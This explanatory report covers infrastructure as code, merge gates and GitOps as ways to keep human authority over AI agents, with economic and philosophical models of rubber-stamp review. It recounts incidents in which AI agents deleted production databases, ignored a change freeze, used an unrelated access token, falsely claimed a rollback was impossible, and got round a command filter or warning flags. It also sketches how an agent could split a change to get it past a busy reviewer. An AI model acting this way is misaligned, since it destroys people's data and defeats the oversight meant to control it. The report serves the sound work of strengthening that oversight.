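# Infrastructure as code and change review as means of keeping human authority over AI-run operations

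## What are infrastructure as code and change review?

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks, storage and permissions in text files, which a program then turns into real resources. In change review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change before it takes effect. Many organizations that run software in the cloud combine the two, so that an engineer edits a file, a colleague reads the edit, and a program carries it out. Teams adopted these practices to catch engineers' mistakes and keep a record of who changed what.

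Infrastructure changes are now also written and applied by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by running commands, editing files or calling services themselves. This has given infrastructure as code and change review a further use. If every change has to pass through a file that a person reads and approves, people might keep authority over the infrastructure even where agents do nearly all the work. But approval might become a formality if agents produce more changes than anyone can read. The outcome depends heavily on the details of how changes are written, reviewed and applied.

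### From commands to files

Before these tools existed, an administrator changed a machine by logging in and typing commands. The result depended on the order of the commands and on what the machine already contained, and often the only record was the administrator's memory. Scripts saved typing, but a script is still a list of steps, and a step that works on a fresh machine can fail or do damage on one where it has already run.

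In 1993, Mark Burgess looked after a small group of Unix workstations of several kinds at Oslo University, and his scripts were filling up with exceptions for each kind. He wrote CFEngine to "document desired state, rather than change algorithms", as he put it in *Cfengine some facts*. The administrator describes how the machine should be, and CFEngine works out the steps. This kind of description is called declarative configuration, as opposed to imperative configuration, which lists the commands to run.

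Burgess (2005), in *A Tiny Overview of Cfengine*, gave the idea a precise form. Let q be whatever state a machine is in, q₀ the state that the file describes, and Ô the tool's repair operation. The operation is convergent if

Ôq = q₀ and Ôq₀ = q₀.

So the tool moves a machine from any starting state to the described one, and then leaves it alone. This is stricter than idempotence, Ô² = Ô, which requires only that two runs have the same effect as one. A tool that always ended up in the same wrong state would still be idempotent. Complicated repairs may need several runs, so the tool runs repeatedly. According to CFEngine's documentation, it runs every five minutes by default, and a program on each machine tries to contact a central server before each run. Burgess also observed that many users ran CFEngine only when installing a machine, or embedded ordinary shell commands in its declarative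 files.

Later tools applied the same idea to more of the infrastructure. Puppet, like CFEngine, manages what is on a machine. Terraform, which HashiCorp released in 2014, creates the machines themselves, along with networks, databases and access rights, by calling a cloud provider's programming interface. Kubernetes, which Google released the same year, runs packaged software across many machines and keeps comparing what is running with what its files describe. By then a text file could change nearly anything in a data center, which is why Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, distinguish infrastructure changes from ordinary code edits. They point out that applying an infrastructure change can give an account new rights, expose a network or start a large bill.

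### One ordinary change, from edit to log entry

Suppose a team wants a storage bucket, a named container for files in Amazon's cloud, to hold its monthly reports. The team keeps its Terraform files in a repository, a shared folder in which the program Git records every version. An engineer makes a separate working copy, called a branch, and adds two short blocks, which follow the pattern in AWS's *Understanding Terraform resources*:

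```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "example-monthly-reports"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_versioning" "reports" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  versioning_configuration {
    status = "Enabled"
  }
}
```

The upper block declares the bucket, and the lower one sets it to keep old copies of overwritten files. HashiCorp's *Terraform AWS Provider 4.0 Refactors S3 Bucket Resource* explains that the company moved such settings into separate blocks because the bucket block had grown unwieldy. The bucket does not exist in the cloud yet.

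The engineer now opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that the hosting site shows line by line and holds until someone accepts it. Opening the request triggers automatic checks. *CI/CD Pipelines for Infrastructure Code* (2026) lists a typical series, in which programs check the formatting and syntax, look for errors specific to the cloud provider and scan for security problems. A team can also add its own machine-enforced rules, called policy as code, such as a rule that no bucket may be open to the public.

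Then comes the plan, Terraform's preview of what it would create, alter or destroy. To make it, Terraform needs to know which real resources belong to which lines of configuration, and it keeps that record in a state file. HashiCorp's *State* describes the file as a set of one-to-one bindings, which Terraform updates against the real infrastructure before each operation. The new bucket has no entry, so the plan proposes to create it. Shortened a little, it looks like this:

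```
  # aws_s3_bucket.reports will be created
  + resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
      + arn    = (known after apply)
      + bucket = "example-monthly-reports"
      + id     = (known after apply)
    }

  # aws_s3_bucket_versioning.reports will be created
  + resource "aws_s3_bucket_versioning" "reports" {
      + bucket = (known after apply)
      + versioning_configuration {
          + status = "Enabled"
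        }
    }

Plan: 2 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

"Known after apply" marks values that do not exist until the resource is created, so reviewers cannot check them in advance. In the workflow from HashiCorp's *Automate Terraform with GitHub Actions*, the service runs a speculative plan, which cannot modify anything, and the workflow posts a comment on the pull request. The comment contains the three counts from the plan's last line and a link to the full plan. A reviewer who reads only the comment learns that two resources will be created, but has to open the full plan to see which ones.

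Reviewers need the plan as well as the edited lines because the plan can show changes that the lines don't reveal. In *Upgrade and refactor Terraform modules*, Sloggett edits the configuration of an existing bucket, raising the version numbers of a module (a reusable package of Terraform code) and of the plug-in that connects Terraform to Amazon. The plan for this routine-looking edit shows Terraform removing the encryption block from the bucket and creating a separate encryption resource. Even after he links the new resource to the existing setting, the plan still shows the removal, which he traces to a bug in that version of the plug-in.

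A merge gate holds the change back until a colleague has read the edit and the plan and approved them. The gate is a condition that the system enforces before it accepts a change into the main branch, which is the authoritative version of the files. GitHub, the best-known code hosting site, lets a gate require a given number of approvals, approval from the files' designated owner, and passing checks, according to its page *About protected branches*. A team can also make approvals lapse when the author pushes new code, so that nobody can add unreviewed code to an approved request. Most of this is optional. By default, the restrictions do not apply to administrators, a skipped check counts as passed, and anyone with write access can set a check's result unless the team has tied that check to one particular app.

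After the approval, the engineer merges the pull request. In HashiCorp's workflow, the merge starts the apply, the step in which Terraform makes the changes, and no person confirms anything after that point. The workflow also starts a new run from the merged files instead of reusing the earlier plan, so Terraform's changes can differ from those the reviewer saw if somebody has altered the live system in the meantime. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that a team can instead save a plan to a file and apply that file. Terraform then makes only the listed changes and does not prompt for approval. *CI/CD Pipelines for Infrastructure Code* recommends saved plans for this reason, with a manual approval before the apply. However, its sample code makes a new plan after the merge and applies that one, so the saved file protects the team only if the person giving the manual approval reads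 the later plan.

The bucket exists about two seconds later. The apply step adds a comment to the run with the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the files. Anyone with access can use the hash to find the merged pull request, along with its author, its approver and the times. This record of who proposed, approved and applied a change, and when, is the audit trail, and it is spread over several systems. Amazon's part of it is limited because the pipeline signs in with a stored key, so Amazon's records can identify the key but not the engineer.

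A storage bucket can go live all at once, but teams prefer a staged rollout for a change that might break something for users. They release the change to a small share of machines or users, watch for problems, and widen the release only if nothing breaks. Teams can also test changes in a staging environment, which is a separate copy of the system. GitHub can require a successful deployment to a staging environment before it allows a merge.

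### Drift and GitOps

Suppose that a month later someone switches off the bucket's versioning through Amazon's web page. The bucket no longer matches the code, a difference called drift. Terraform will detect the drift and propose switching versioning back on only when someone next makes a plan. A bucket made entirely by hand is harder to find because it has neither a configuration block nor an entry in the state file, so it won't appear in any plan.

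GitOps is an answer to drift. The company Weaveworks used the word for its own way of working, which Governor (2017), in *Oh Hai GitOps. What is GitOps?*, summarized as operations by pull request. A single Git repository described the whole system, people made operational changes by pull request, and comparison tools raised an alert in the team's chat when the live system diverged. A year later the definition had hardened. In Software Engineering Daily's *Gitops* (2018), infrastructure that diverges from the repository should adjust itself automatically. OpenGitOps, a standards group whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, has since put the practice into four principles:

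- The wanted state is declarative.
- Its storage keeps every version and does not allow anyone to rewrite one.
- Software fetches it automatically from there.
- Software keeps comparing the live system with it and tries to close any gap.

(The group speaks of "software agents" here. It means ordinary programs that follow fixed rules, as CFEngine's did, and not AI agents.)

In the bucket example, Terraform acted once, when the merge triggered it. Under GitOps, a program continually corrects the live system to match the repository, so people decide what the system should be by changing the repository. Anyone who can merge there can change the live system without logging in to it. If someone repairs a live machine directly, the program may undo the repair within minutes unless they also add it to the repository or suspend the program.

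### What an AI agent can do at each step

Software was opening pull requests well before AI agents did. Sloggett recommends Renovate or Dependabot, bots with the fixed task of watching for new versions of a dependency and proposing the upgrade. An AI agent can take a request in ordinary language ("we need somewhere to keep the monthly reports"), write the configuration, open the pull request and revise it in response to a reviewer's comments. Microsoft's *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026) describes agents doing all of this, and also detecting drift, drafting the fix, asking for approval and carrying the fix out. An agent can also read and comment on another author's edit and plan, and a team can let its verdict count at the merge gate. An agent with the right credentials can run the apply, or skip Terraform and call the cloud provider's interface directly.

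Teams therefore have a range of arrangements to choose from, which differ in what is left for a person to decide.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | What a person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent drafts, person submits | Writes the files; a developer opens the pull request under their own name | Whether to submit the change and whether to merge it |
| Agent proposes, person applies | Opens the pull request and revises it | Whether to merge, and when to run the apply |
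| Agent proposes, pipeline applies | The same | Whether to merge; the apply follows by itself |
| Agent proposes, checks decide | Opens a pull request that merges automatically once the checks pass | Nothing for the single change; people choose the checks |
| Agent asks, then applies | Acts on the cloud directly, but stops for approval at risky steps | Whether to allow those steps |
| Agent applies on its own | Runs the apply or calls the cloud without asking | Nothing beforehand; people can read the record later |

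Outsiders cannot always tell which arrangement is in force. Barrak and colleagues collected about 349,000 infrastructure pull requests that people, bots and agents had opened on GitHub between January 2025 and May 2026. They had to distinguish "disclosed" agents, which open requests from their own accounts or with a visible signature, from "silent" agents, whose work appears under a developer's or a bot's name. Silent agents can be identified only by small traces in the commits, such as a co-author line. Excluding bots, 12.3% of the apparently human requests had such traces. Barrak and colleagues count an agent's work as human if it leaves no trace, and their data omit changes that agents make directly to the cloud, without a pull request.

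The Microsoft article also contains a forecast. Arnaud Lheureux and David Wright, who wrote it, work at Microsoft but give the views as their own. They argue that infrastructure code is the system of record today because people can review it, audit it and roll it back. In the longer run, they expect policies, architecture documents and diagrams to take over that role. Agents would produce configuration from these as needed, or do without it, and the agent's own record of its steps would serve as evidence that the result matches the intent. They offer this as a hypothesis, without data, in an article that also promotes Microsoft's products. If they are right, the file a reviewer reads today would no longer determine what exists, and reviewers would depend much more on the agent's records of its own work.

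### Why this matters for human control

An AI agent runs on computers, acts through an account with permissions that somebody granted, and leaves traces in logs. On a cloud platform, people manage all of these with the same kind of file as the bucket. Barrak and colleagues' classification of infrastructure changes includes identity and access, computing capacity, secrets, and logging and monitoring among its resource types. An agent that maintains a company's infrastructure may therefore end up managing the machines it runs on, the permissions that limit it and the logs people use to check on it. If it shortens log retention to save money, or widens a role because a task failed for lack of access, it reduces people's control as much as if it had meant to escape oversight.

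The controls on review can be kept in the same repository as the code under review. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the workflow files that run the plan and the apply are stored with the configuration they check, and the learner's practice pull request edits those workflow files. Microsoft's article recommends keeping an agent's written instructions next to the code, so that a single pull request can update both. An agent allowed to open pull requests in such a repository could propose changes to its own rules, and the reviewer would see them as a few edited lines among the rest.

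## How are these practices supposed to keep people in charge?

HashiCorp puts the case for these practices in two short sentences: "The agent can propose. It should not decide." Six things have to be true before that arrangement leaves people in charge of the infrastructure:

1. Every change passes through the gate.
2. A reviewer can understand what the change will do.
3. The reviewer has the time to examine the change and is willing to refuse it.
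4. People can undo a bad change.
5. The record shows who proposed, approved and applied each change.
6. The agent does not control the gate.

Suppose an agent's task fails because the agent lacks permission to read a storage bucket, and the agent proposes to widen its own role. If it also holds a key that lets it edit roles directly, it can widen the role without approval (premise 1). If it can change the repository's settings, it can switch off the approval requirement (premise 6). If it can do neither, a person has to review the request. She may approve it by mistake because she can't work out what forty new permissions allow in combination (premise 2), or because it is her thirtieth request of the afternoon (premise 3). The team can then narrow the role again, but that won't bring back data that has already left the bucket (premise 4). The team can use the log to find out which approval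 to look at (premise 5).

Four of the premises concern engineering: changes pass through the gate, they can be undone, they are recorded, and the agent can't alter the gate's settings. Any of these may be false at a particular company, but an engineer can check by listing the accounts with write access, rehearsing a rollback, reading the logs and trying to merge with the agent's credentials. The other two concern people: the approver understands the change and is ready to refuse it. A merge gate can require an approval, but it can't ensure either of these. Tools affect how well the approver understands a change because they determine what the plan shows, but somebody still has to read the plan.

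A company could therefore get all the engineering right and still have its AI agents making the decisions. Economists described the same situation among human employees long before AI agents existed.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its examples include top executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims are not too different.

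In their model, a principal (here the reviewer, acting for her organization) and an agent choose one project from several, or none. At first neither knows what any project is worth, and at least one is bad enough that doing nothing is better than picking blindly. Both then try to find out. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes the one he prefers and she accepts it. If neither does, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff is

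E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where

- B is the value to the principal of the project she would choose if she were informed;
- E is the probability that she becomes informed;
- e is the probability that the agent becomes informed;
- α, the congruence parameter, is the fraction of B she can expect from the project the agent prefers (above 0 and at most 1);
- g(E) is what it costs her, in time and effort, to reach E.

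In this model, the uninformed principal rubber-stamps the proposal because accepting is her best move, not because she is lazy. She expects α·B from accepting and nothing from refusing.

An example with invented numbers shows how a reviewer can lose control as her queue grows. Suppose the best way of making a change is worth 100 and any other workable way is worth nothing. The agent finds a workable way 95% of the time (e = 0.95), and in 80% of those cases it is also the best one (α = 0.8). Leaving a change to the agent is then worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 100 = 76 on average, so the reviewer gains 24 by becoming informed. Suppose also that her effort reduces her payoff by 15x², where x is the sum of E over all the changes in her queue. Her best total effort is where the marginal loss, 30x, equals 24, so x = 0.8. This total is the same however long the queue is, so her effort per change falls as the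 queue grows.

| Changes in the queue | E for each change | Reviewer makes the choice | Agent's choice goes through | Wrong choice goes through | Average payoff per change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% | 19% | 3.8% | 85.6 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 10% | 85.5% | 17.1% | 77.2 |
| 80 | 0.01 | 1% | 94% | 18.8% | 76.1 |

(In the remaining cases nobody finds a workable option.)

The reviewer can refuse any change in any row, so her formal authority never shrinks. But with eighty changes in the queue, she decides about one in a hundred by her own judgment. The total payoff rises from about 86 to about 6,090 because the organization gets eighty changes instead of one, so a manager who watched only output would have no reason to slow the agent down.

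Human control also weakens if the agent gets better. If e is 0.99 and α is 0.98, with a single change in the queue, leaving the change to the agent is worth 97, reviewing it gains only 3, and the best E drops from 0.8 to 0.1. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies a related problem, in which a principal gives a decision to either a person or an AI system. If the principal wants the person to keep making the effort to learn about the options, she becomes more likely to give that person the decision and to invest less in the AI's reliability. I don't know of a company that has bought a worse agent to keep its reviewers attentive, but the model gives a reason to consider it.

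### Overloaded reviewers

Aghion and Tirole argue that a principal who oversees too many activities has little time to learn about each one, so she loses effective control and endorses many projects that are not the best for her. They nevertheless find that the best organizations are always overloaded, in the sense that the last subordinate hired would reduce profit if everyone's behavior stayed the same. Behavior changes because subordinates expect a busy principal to overrule them less often, so they put more effort into finding good projects. A principal with free time could get the same benefit by staying out of their work, but they would not believe she would keep doing so.

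This benefit probably doesn't carry over to AI agents, because an agent's effort doesn't obviously depend on how likely a reviewer is to refuse the result. Overloading an AI agent's reviewer therefore allows more changes but reduces control, without the gain in initiative that made overload worthwhile with human staff.

Urgency has a similar effect to overload. When a decision loses value quickly, the principal in the model makes only a cursory investigation, and if α is high enough she makes none. An agent's fix for a system that is down is a good example of such a decision. Requiring a second approval may not help much. If several principals share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate, and with a quadratic cost of effort like the one above, the chance that at least one of them is informed goes down.

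Aghion and Tirole's model also covers undoing changes afterwards. Under what they call contingent delegation, the agent goes ahead without prior approval, and the principal can evaluate the project later and stop it at a cost. She overrules the agent only when the loss exceeds that cost, so smaller losses stay in place. Easier rollback therefore keeps more authority with people, provided that somebody checks the changes.

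For infrastructure, the model's most doubtful assumption is that the agent's preferred project never does the principal serious harm. In the example above, an unread proposal brings 80. If one proposal in a thousand also causes a loss of 100,000, the average loss is 100 per proposal, which exceeds the 80 gained, so the reviewer should refuse everything she hasn't read. Aghion and Tirole consider harmful projects in a footnote, where an uninformed principal can still use her authority by refusing to approve anything until the agent has shown that the proposal is not harmful.

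That works only with what they call hard information, which the other party can verify immediately and without effort. Soft information is a suggestion that the recipient can only accept or reject. Terraform's plan comes close to hard information about which resources will change, as does a passed check that no storage bucket is public. An agent's own summary of its change is soft. A reviewer who has no time to read everything can still insist on the checks, although they cover only the harms that somebody anticipated.

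Some proposals for lightening the reviewer's load rely on soft information. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, forecasts that an agent will prepare each manual review and give the person a simple risk score and a go/no-go recommendation. The foundation expects this to produce brief, well-informed decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's theory to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system which sets the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. A reviewer who follows the score saves time, but she learns what the agent concluded and little about the change itself.

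α can be below 1 without the agent wanting anything for itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) grants that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although misalignment may still show up in undesirable behavior. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two more ordinary causes. The principal can't write down her whole objective, and the agent acts on sources she never sees, such as a vendor's web page, which she might have rejected. Her remaining remedies are to review the agent's actions and to build limits into the agent. Widening its rights to act saves review time and increases the losses that slip past.

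Aghion and Tirole also suggest that one way to measure real authority is to count how often the principal overrules the agent. For infrastructure, that would be the share of an AI agent's pull requests that reviewers refuse or send back. They warn that a subordinate may stop proposing what he expects the principal to reject. A low refusal rate could mean that the AI agent avoids proposing changes it expects reviewers to refuse, that its work is good, or that nobody is reading it.

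### Tracking and tracing

The model measures whose choice goes through but leaves out responsibility, which was the starting point for philosophers writing about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person may influence only an unimportant part of the process, or may lack the information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for control, which they also intend for civilian systems.

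The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. If those reasons or the facts had been different in a way that matters, the system would have behaved differently. As an example of a system that fails this test, they give an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It sorted its photographs correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

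The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects.

Suppose an agent proposes cutting log retention from a year to thirty days to save on storage. An engineer approves the pull request and Terraform applies it. Her approval tracks a relevant reason if she would have refused had the security team needed the older logs for an investigation. A machine-enforced rule from the security team that blocked such cuts would also track a relevant reason, because the reason need not be the engineer's own. But if she approves whatever the agent sends, her approval tracks no such reason, even if thirty days happens to be enough.

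Tracing requires more than the engineer's name in the log. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the decisions to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Neither group meets the tracing condition. The same could happen here if the team that set up the agent knows it tends to cut logging first when asked to save money, and relies on reviewers to notice, while the reviewer assumes the team has dealt with such problems. The audit trail would then show an approver for a change that nobody was in a position to judge. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing is less about finding someone to blame than about having people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm.

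They also give designers a duty not to make it unduly hard for users to check whether the system lets them do what they ought to do. A pull-request comment that shows only how many resources will change gives users little help with that check.

Both conditions are harder to meet when the harm comes from a series of changes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI secretary that declines meetings for a research leader. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week most of the declined meetings are with students the leader has committed to supervising. An infrastructure agent could similarly build up broad access through small permissions that each fix a real failure. A reviewer could examine every request carefully and still not notice how much access the agent has gained overall.

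Baum and colleagues want people to set out purposes, limits and conditions for calling in a human before the agent starts, and to revise them after inspecting what it did. They propose this in addition to reviewing single actions. Policy as code partly achieves this because a team can cap an agent's total permissions before it makes its first request, but somebody still has to foresee the problem to write the rule.

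### The case in its strongest form

Tool vendors, who have products to sell, make the argument most openly. HashiCorp recommends sending every agent's change through HCP Terraform, its paid hosting service. Firefly, which also sells infrastructure software, describes code as the control plane that makes autonomous management safe. Platform engineers, who build the shared systems that other developers use, have a different stake. They deal with the consequences when a change breaks something, and the argument gives them a continuing role writing the rules and approved templates.

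AI developers benefit if customers believe a person can stop an agent, because companies will then let agents near production systems. Review also shifts some responsibility for a bad change to the customer who approved it. AI developers rely on review for their own systems too. Microsoft, which sells both cloud services and AI agents, is less attached to infrastructure as code than the tool vendors are. It includes direct calls to the cloud among the things an agent may produce, and those calls bypass the merge gate.

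These interests are a reason to check the claims, but the argument is strong whoever makes it. Many companies already have the repositories, gates and logs, and staff who know how to use them. Red Hat reports from its own shared cluster that pull requests replaced quick, undocumented fixes, and that a single revert in Git restores the last good state. Firefly points out that a team can revert an agent's commit without asking the agent to remember and undo what it did. The same automation can also spread mistakes. Semaan and Mcgalliard, two engineers, warn in their 2026 talk *GitOps Gone Wild* that when merges are applied automatically, the typical failure is the wrong thing happening everywhere.

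The practices also require no new science. A team can check in a few minutes whether an AI system's account can push to the main branch, while working out what the system is really aiming at remains an open research problem. The agent doesn't have to be reliable either. Infrastructure as Code, a practitioners' site, responds to the complaint that language models are unpredictable by noting that human engineers are too, and that teams have always managed this with tests and checks.

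The gate's most important advantage is that it works the same way whatever the agent's motives. According to HashiCorp, an agent without permission to administer or override policies cannot bypass a mandatory one, because the platform enforces it. The platform will block a forbidden change whether the agent misunderstood its task, followed a malicious instruction on a web page, or was pursuing its own aim. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, people keep formal authority at any value of α. Strict supervision also has fewer drawbacks than it would with human staff, since an agent probably has no initiative to stifle. The main drawback is the time reviewers must spend, and HashiCorp acknowledges that the bottleneck has moved from writing changes to verifying and approving them.

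An agent's motives still affect how well a reviewer can understand its changes. An agent that makes honest mistakes doesn't hide them, so careful reading will find some. But an agent trying to get a particular change through could split it across several requests, describe each one accurately but unhelpfully, and submit them when the reviewer is busy. The platform could enforce all its rules and still let the change through unless the reviewer caught it.

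## What has happened when AI agents could change infrastructure without review?

The case for these practices depends on every change going through review. In four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an AI agent made changes without review and deleted or disrupted a production system, the live system that customers use. Three happened at very small companies whose founders described the incidents publicly. The fourth happened at Amazon, which disputes much of the press coverage.

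### Three deletions at small companies

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

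Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports from Lemkin's screenshots that the command was `npm run db:push`. Commands with this name usually alter a database's tables to match their description in the code, and they can discard data. The agent had a file of standing instructions to change nothing without permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin says he also repeated the ban eleven times in capital letters. But the agent's sessions had direct access to the production database, and SaaStr concedes that it never expected the preview and development versions of the application to share a single database.

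The agent wrote that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent's explanation for the deletion, that it had "panicked", deserves no more trust than its statement about the rollback. The Stack is skeptical of the story because Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and because "production" overstates the status of a project he had put together quickly to test Replit.

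Replit responded by connecting the agent's sessions to a development database and the published application to a separate production database. An agent that ignores a freeze should now be able to damage only test data.

Alexey Grigorev's case is closer to the practices in this report, because he used infrastructure as code and was watching while it happened. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering, and he teaches Terraform himself. In February 2026 he was moving a second website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from that of the course platform. He combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, as he writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent could run Terraform against his live account, and he had switched off its permission prompts, as he explains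 in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The deletion took several steps:

1. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to create about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six. The agent had begun applying the plan before he could object.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him the list first.
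3. He copied an archive of his old Terraform folder to the new laptop. The agent unpacked it over the current files, so the state file now listed the real course platform. He didn't notice.
4. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, as a simpler way to finish the cleanup. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run.

The command removed the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and course results. It also removed the automatic snapshots he was counting on as backups. Amazon had a copy that he couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now pays about 10% more because of the support plan he bought that night.

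Grigorev had added the new site to the existing configuration, but deleting the course platform required no edit, so a pull request showing only edited files would not have revealed the deletion. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for someone to type "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips that step. He blames himself, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He now reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

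The third founder, Jer Crane, runs PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On a Friday in April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an access token from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without realizing that it could also delete data.

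The agent sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`. Within nine seconds, it had deleted the production database and the backups Railway kept in the same volume. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently all of it.

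Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with most of this. The main disagreement is over tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway's screens didn't make the right choice obvious. He also says that deletions made in the web dashboard, which people usually use, took effect only after 48 hours, while those made through the programming interface, which programs use, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to the programming interface.

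### Amazon's Kiro agent

The Amazon incident happened earlier, in December 2025. The Financial Times made it public, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes to a system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon replied that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, and only in one of 39 regions. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The reply doesn't describe the agent's task, the command or the recovery steps. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage at its cloud business, saying that event happened elsewhere in the company.

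In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people, and that the agent was working with its operator's permissions.

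Amazon is probably right that a person with the same role could have caused the same interruption. But that doesn't justify saying the cause was "not AI", because the agent chose to make the deletion that the role allowed, if the newspaper's sources are right. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests it considered the lack of review part of the problem.

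### How much these incidents can prove

These cases are a poor sample. Lemkin and Crane were angry customers with an audience, Grigorev writes a newsletter, and the Amazon story depends on unnamed employees. A company that quietly restores its database has little reason to publish anything. The accounts also don't show how many other agents had similar access and did no harm, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

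Collections of incidents don't give reliable counts. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), a machine-written entry based on press reports, describes Grigorev's data as lost, although Amazon restored it. Counting permanent losses from such entries would give too high a number, and counting all deletions would miss the ones that never reached the press. All three founders eventually got their data back, although none knew at first that a usable copy existed.

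People and ordinary software make similar mistakes. Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of the Australian pension fund UniSuper, and members could not see their balances for a few weeks, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*. No AI agent was involved, and UniSuper had backups elsewhere. Amazon blamed an earlier outage on a bug in automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

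The incidents therefore don't show that agents are more dangerous than engineers with the same access. Grigorev thinks the agent made a difference in his case, because he would never have unpacked a production state file into that folder and then run `destroy` by hand. Abdelwahab claims more broadly that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going, but he gives no data.

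Premise 1 doesn't depend on a failure rate, though, because a single usable path around the gate makes it false for a company. In all four cases, the agent used access that somebody had given it or left within its reach. None of the agents is reported to have broken through a working access control, so the incidents provide little evidence about how well such controls would hold against an agent looking for weaknesses.

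### Rules in a prompt and limits in credentials

An instruction in a prompt is part of the model's input, and it makes some actions less likely. Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". With a limit in credentials, the database or cloud service that receives a request checks the sender's permissions and refuses the request if the required one is missing. As with HashiCorp's mandatory policies, the agent's reasons for the request make no difference.

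| Incident | Instruction or default setting | What the agent's access allowed | A limit that would have applied anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | No changes without permission | Changes to the live database | A connection to test data only |
| Grigorev | Leave production alone and show the list first | Any Terraform command on the live account | No production credentials on the laptop |
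| PocketOS | No destructive commands unless the user asks | Anything in the Railway account, through the token it found | A token that works only for domains |
| Amazon Kiro | Ask for authorization before acting | Whatever its operator could do | A role that cannot delete the environment |

As a compromise, some teams use a filter that blocks dangerous commands by name. Grigorev repeats a story from social media in which a filter stopped an agent from running `rm -rf`, the standard command for deleting a folder and everything in it. The agent then wrote a short Python program that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but the weakness is real, because there are many ways to delete a file and whoever writes the filter has to anticipate all of them.

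Warnings can also fail to stop an agent. Prisma, which makes database software, points out that when a warning stops an automated run, the error message often includes the option that overrides it. A person who reads "accept data loss" might hesitate, but an agent trying to complete the run may just add the option. Prisma links to a report in which a request to add one field ended with 87 deleted tables, because a settings file pointed at the production database.

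PocketOS also shows how a team can misjudge how far credentials limit an agent. Crane's agent was working on staging, and he may well have thought it had access only to staging. In practice it had the combined permissions of every key it could read, including one in a file unrelated to its work. To know what its agent can do, a team has to search the agent's whole working environment for keys and check what each one permits.

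### How to enforce the gate

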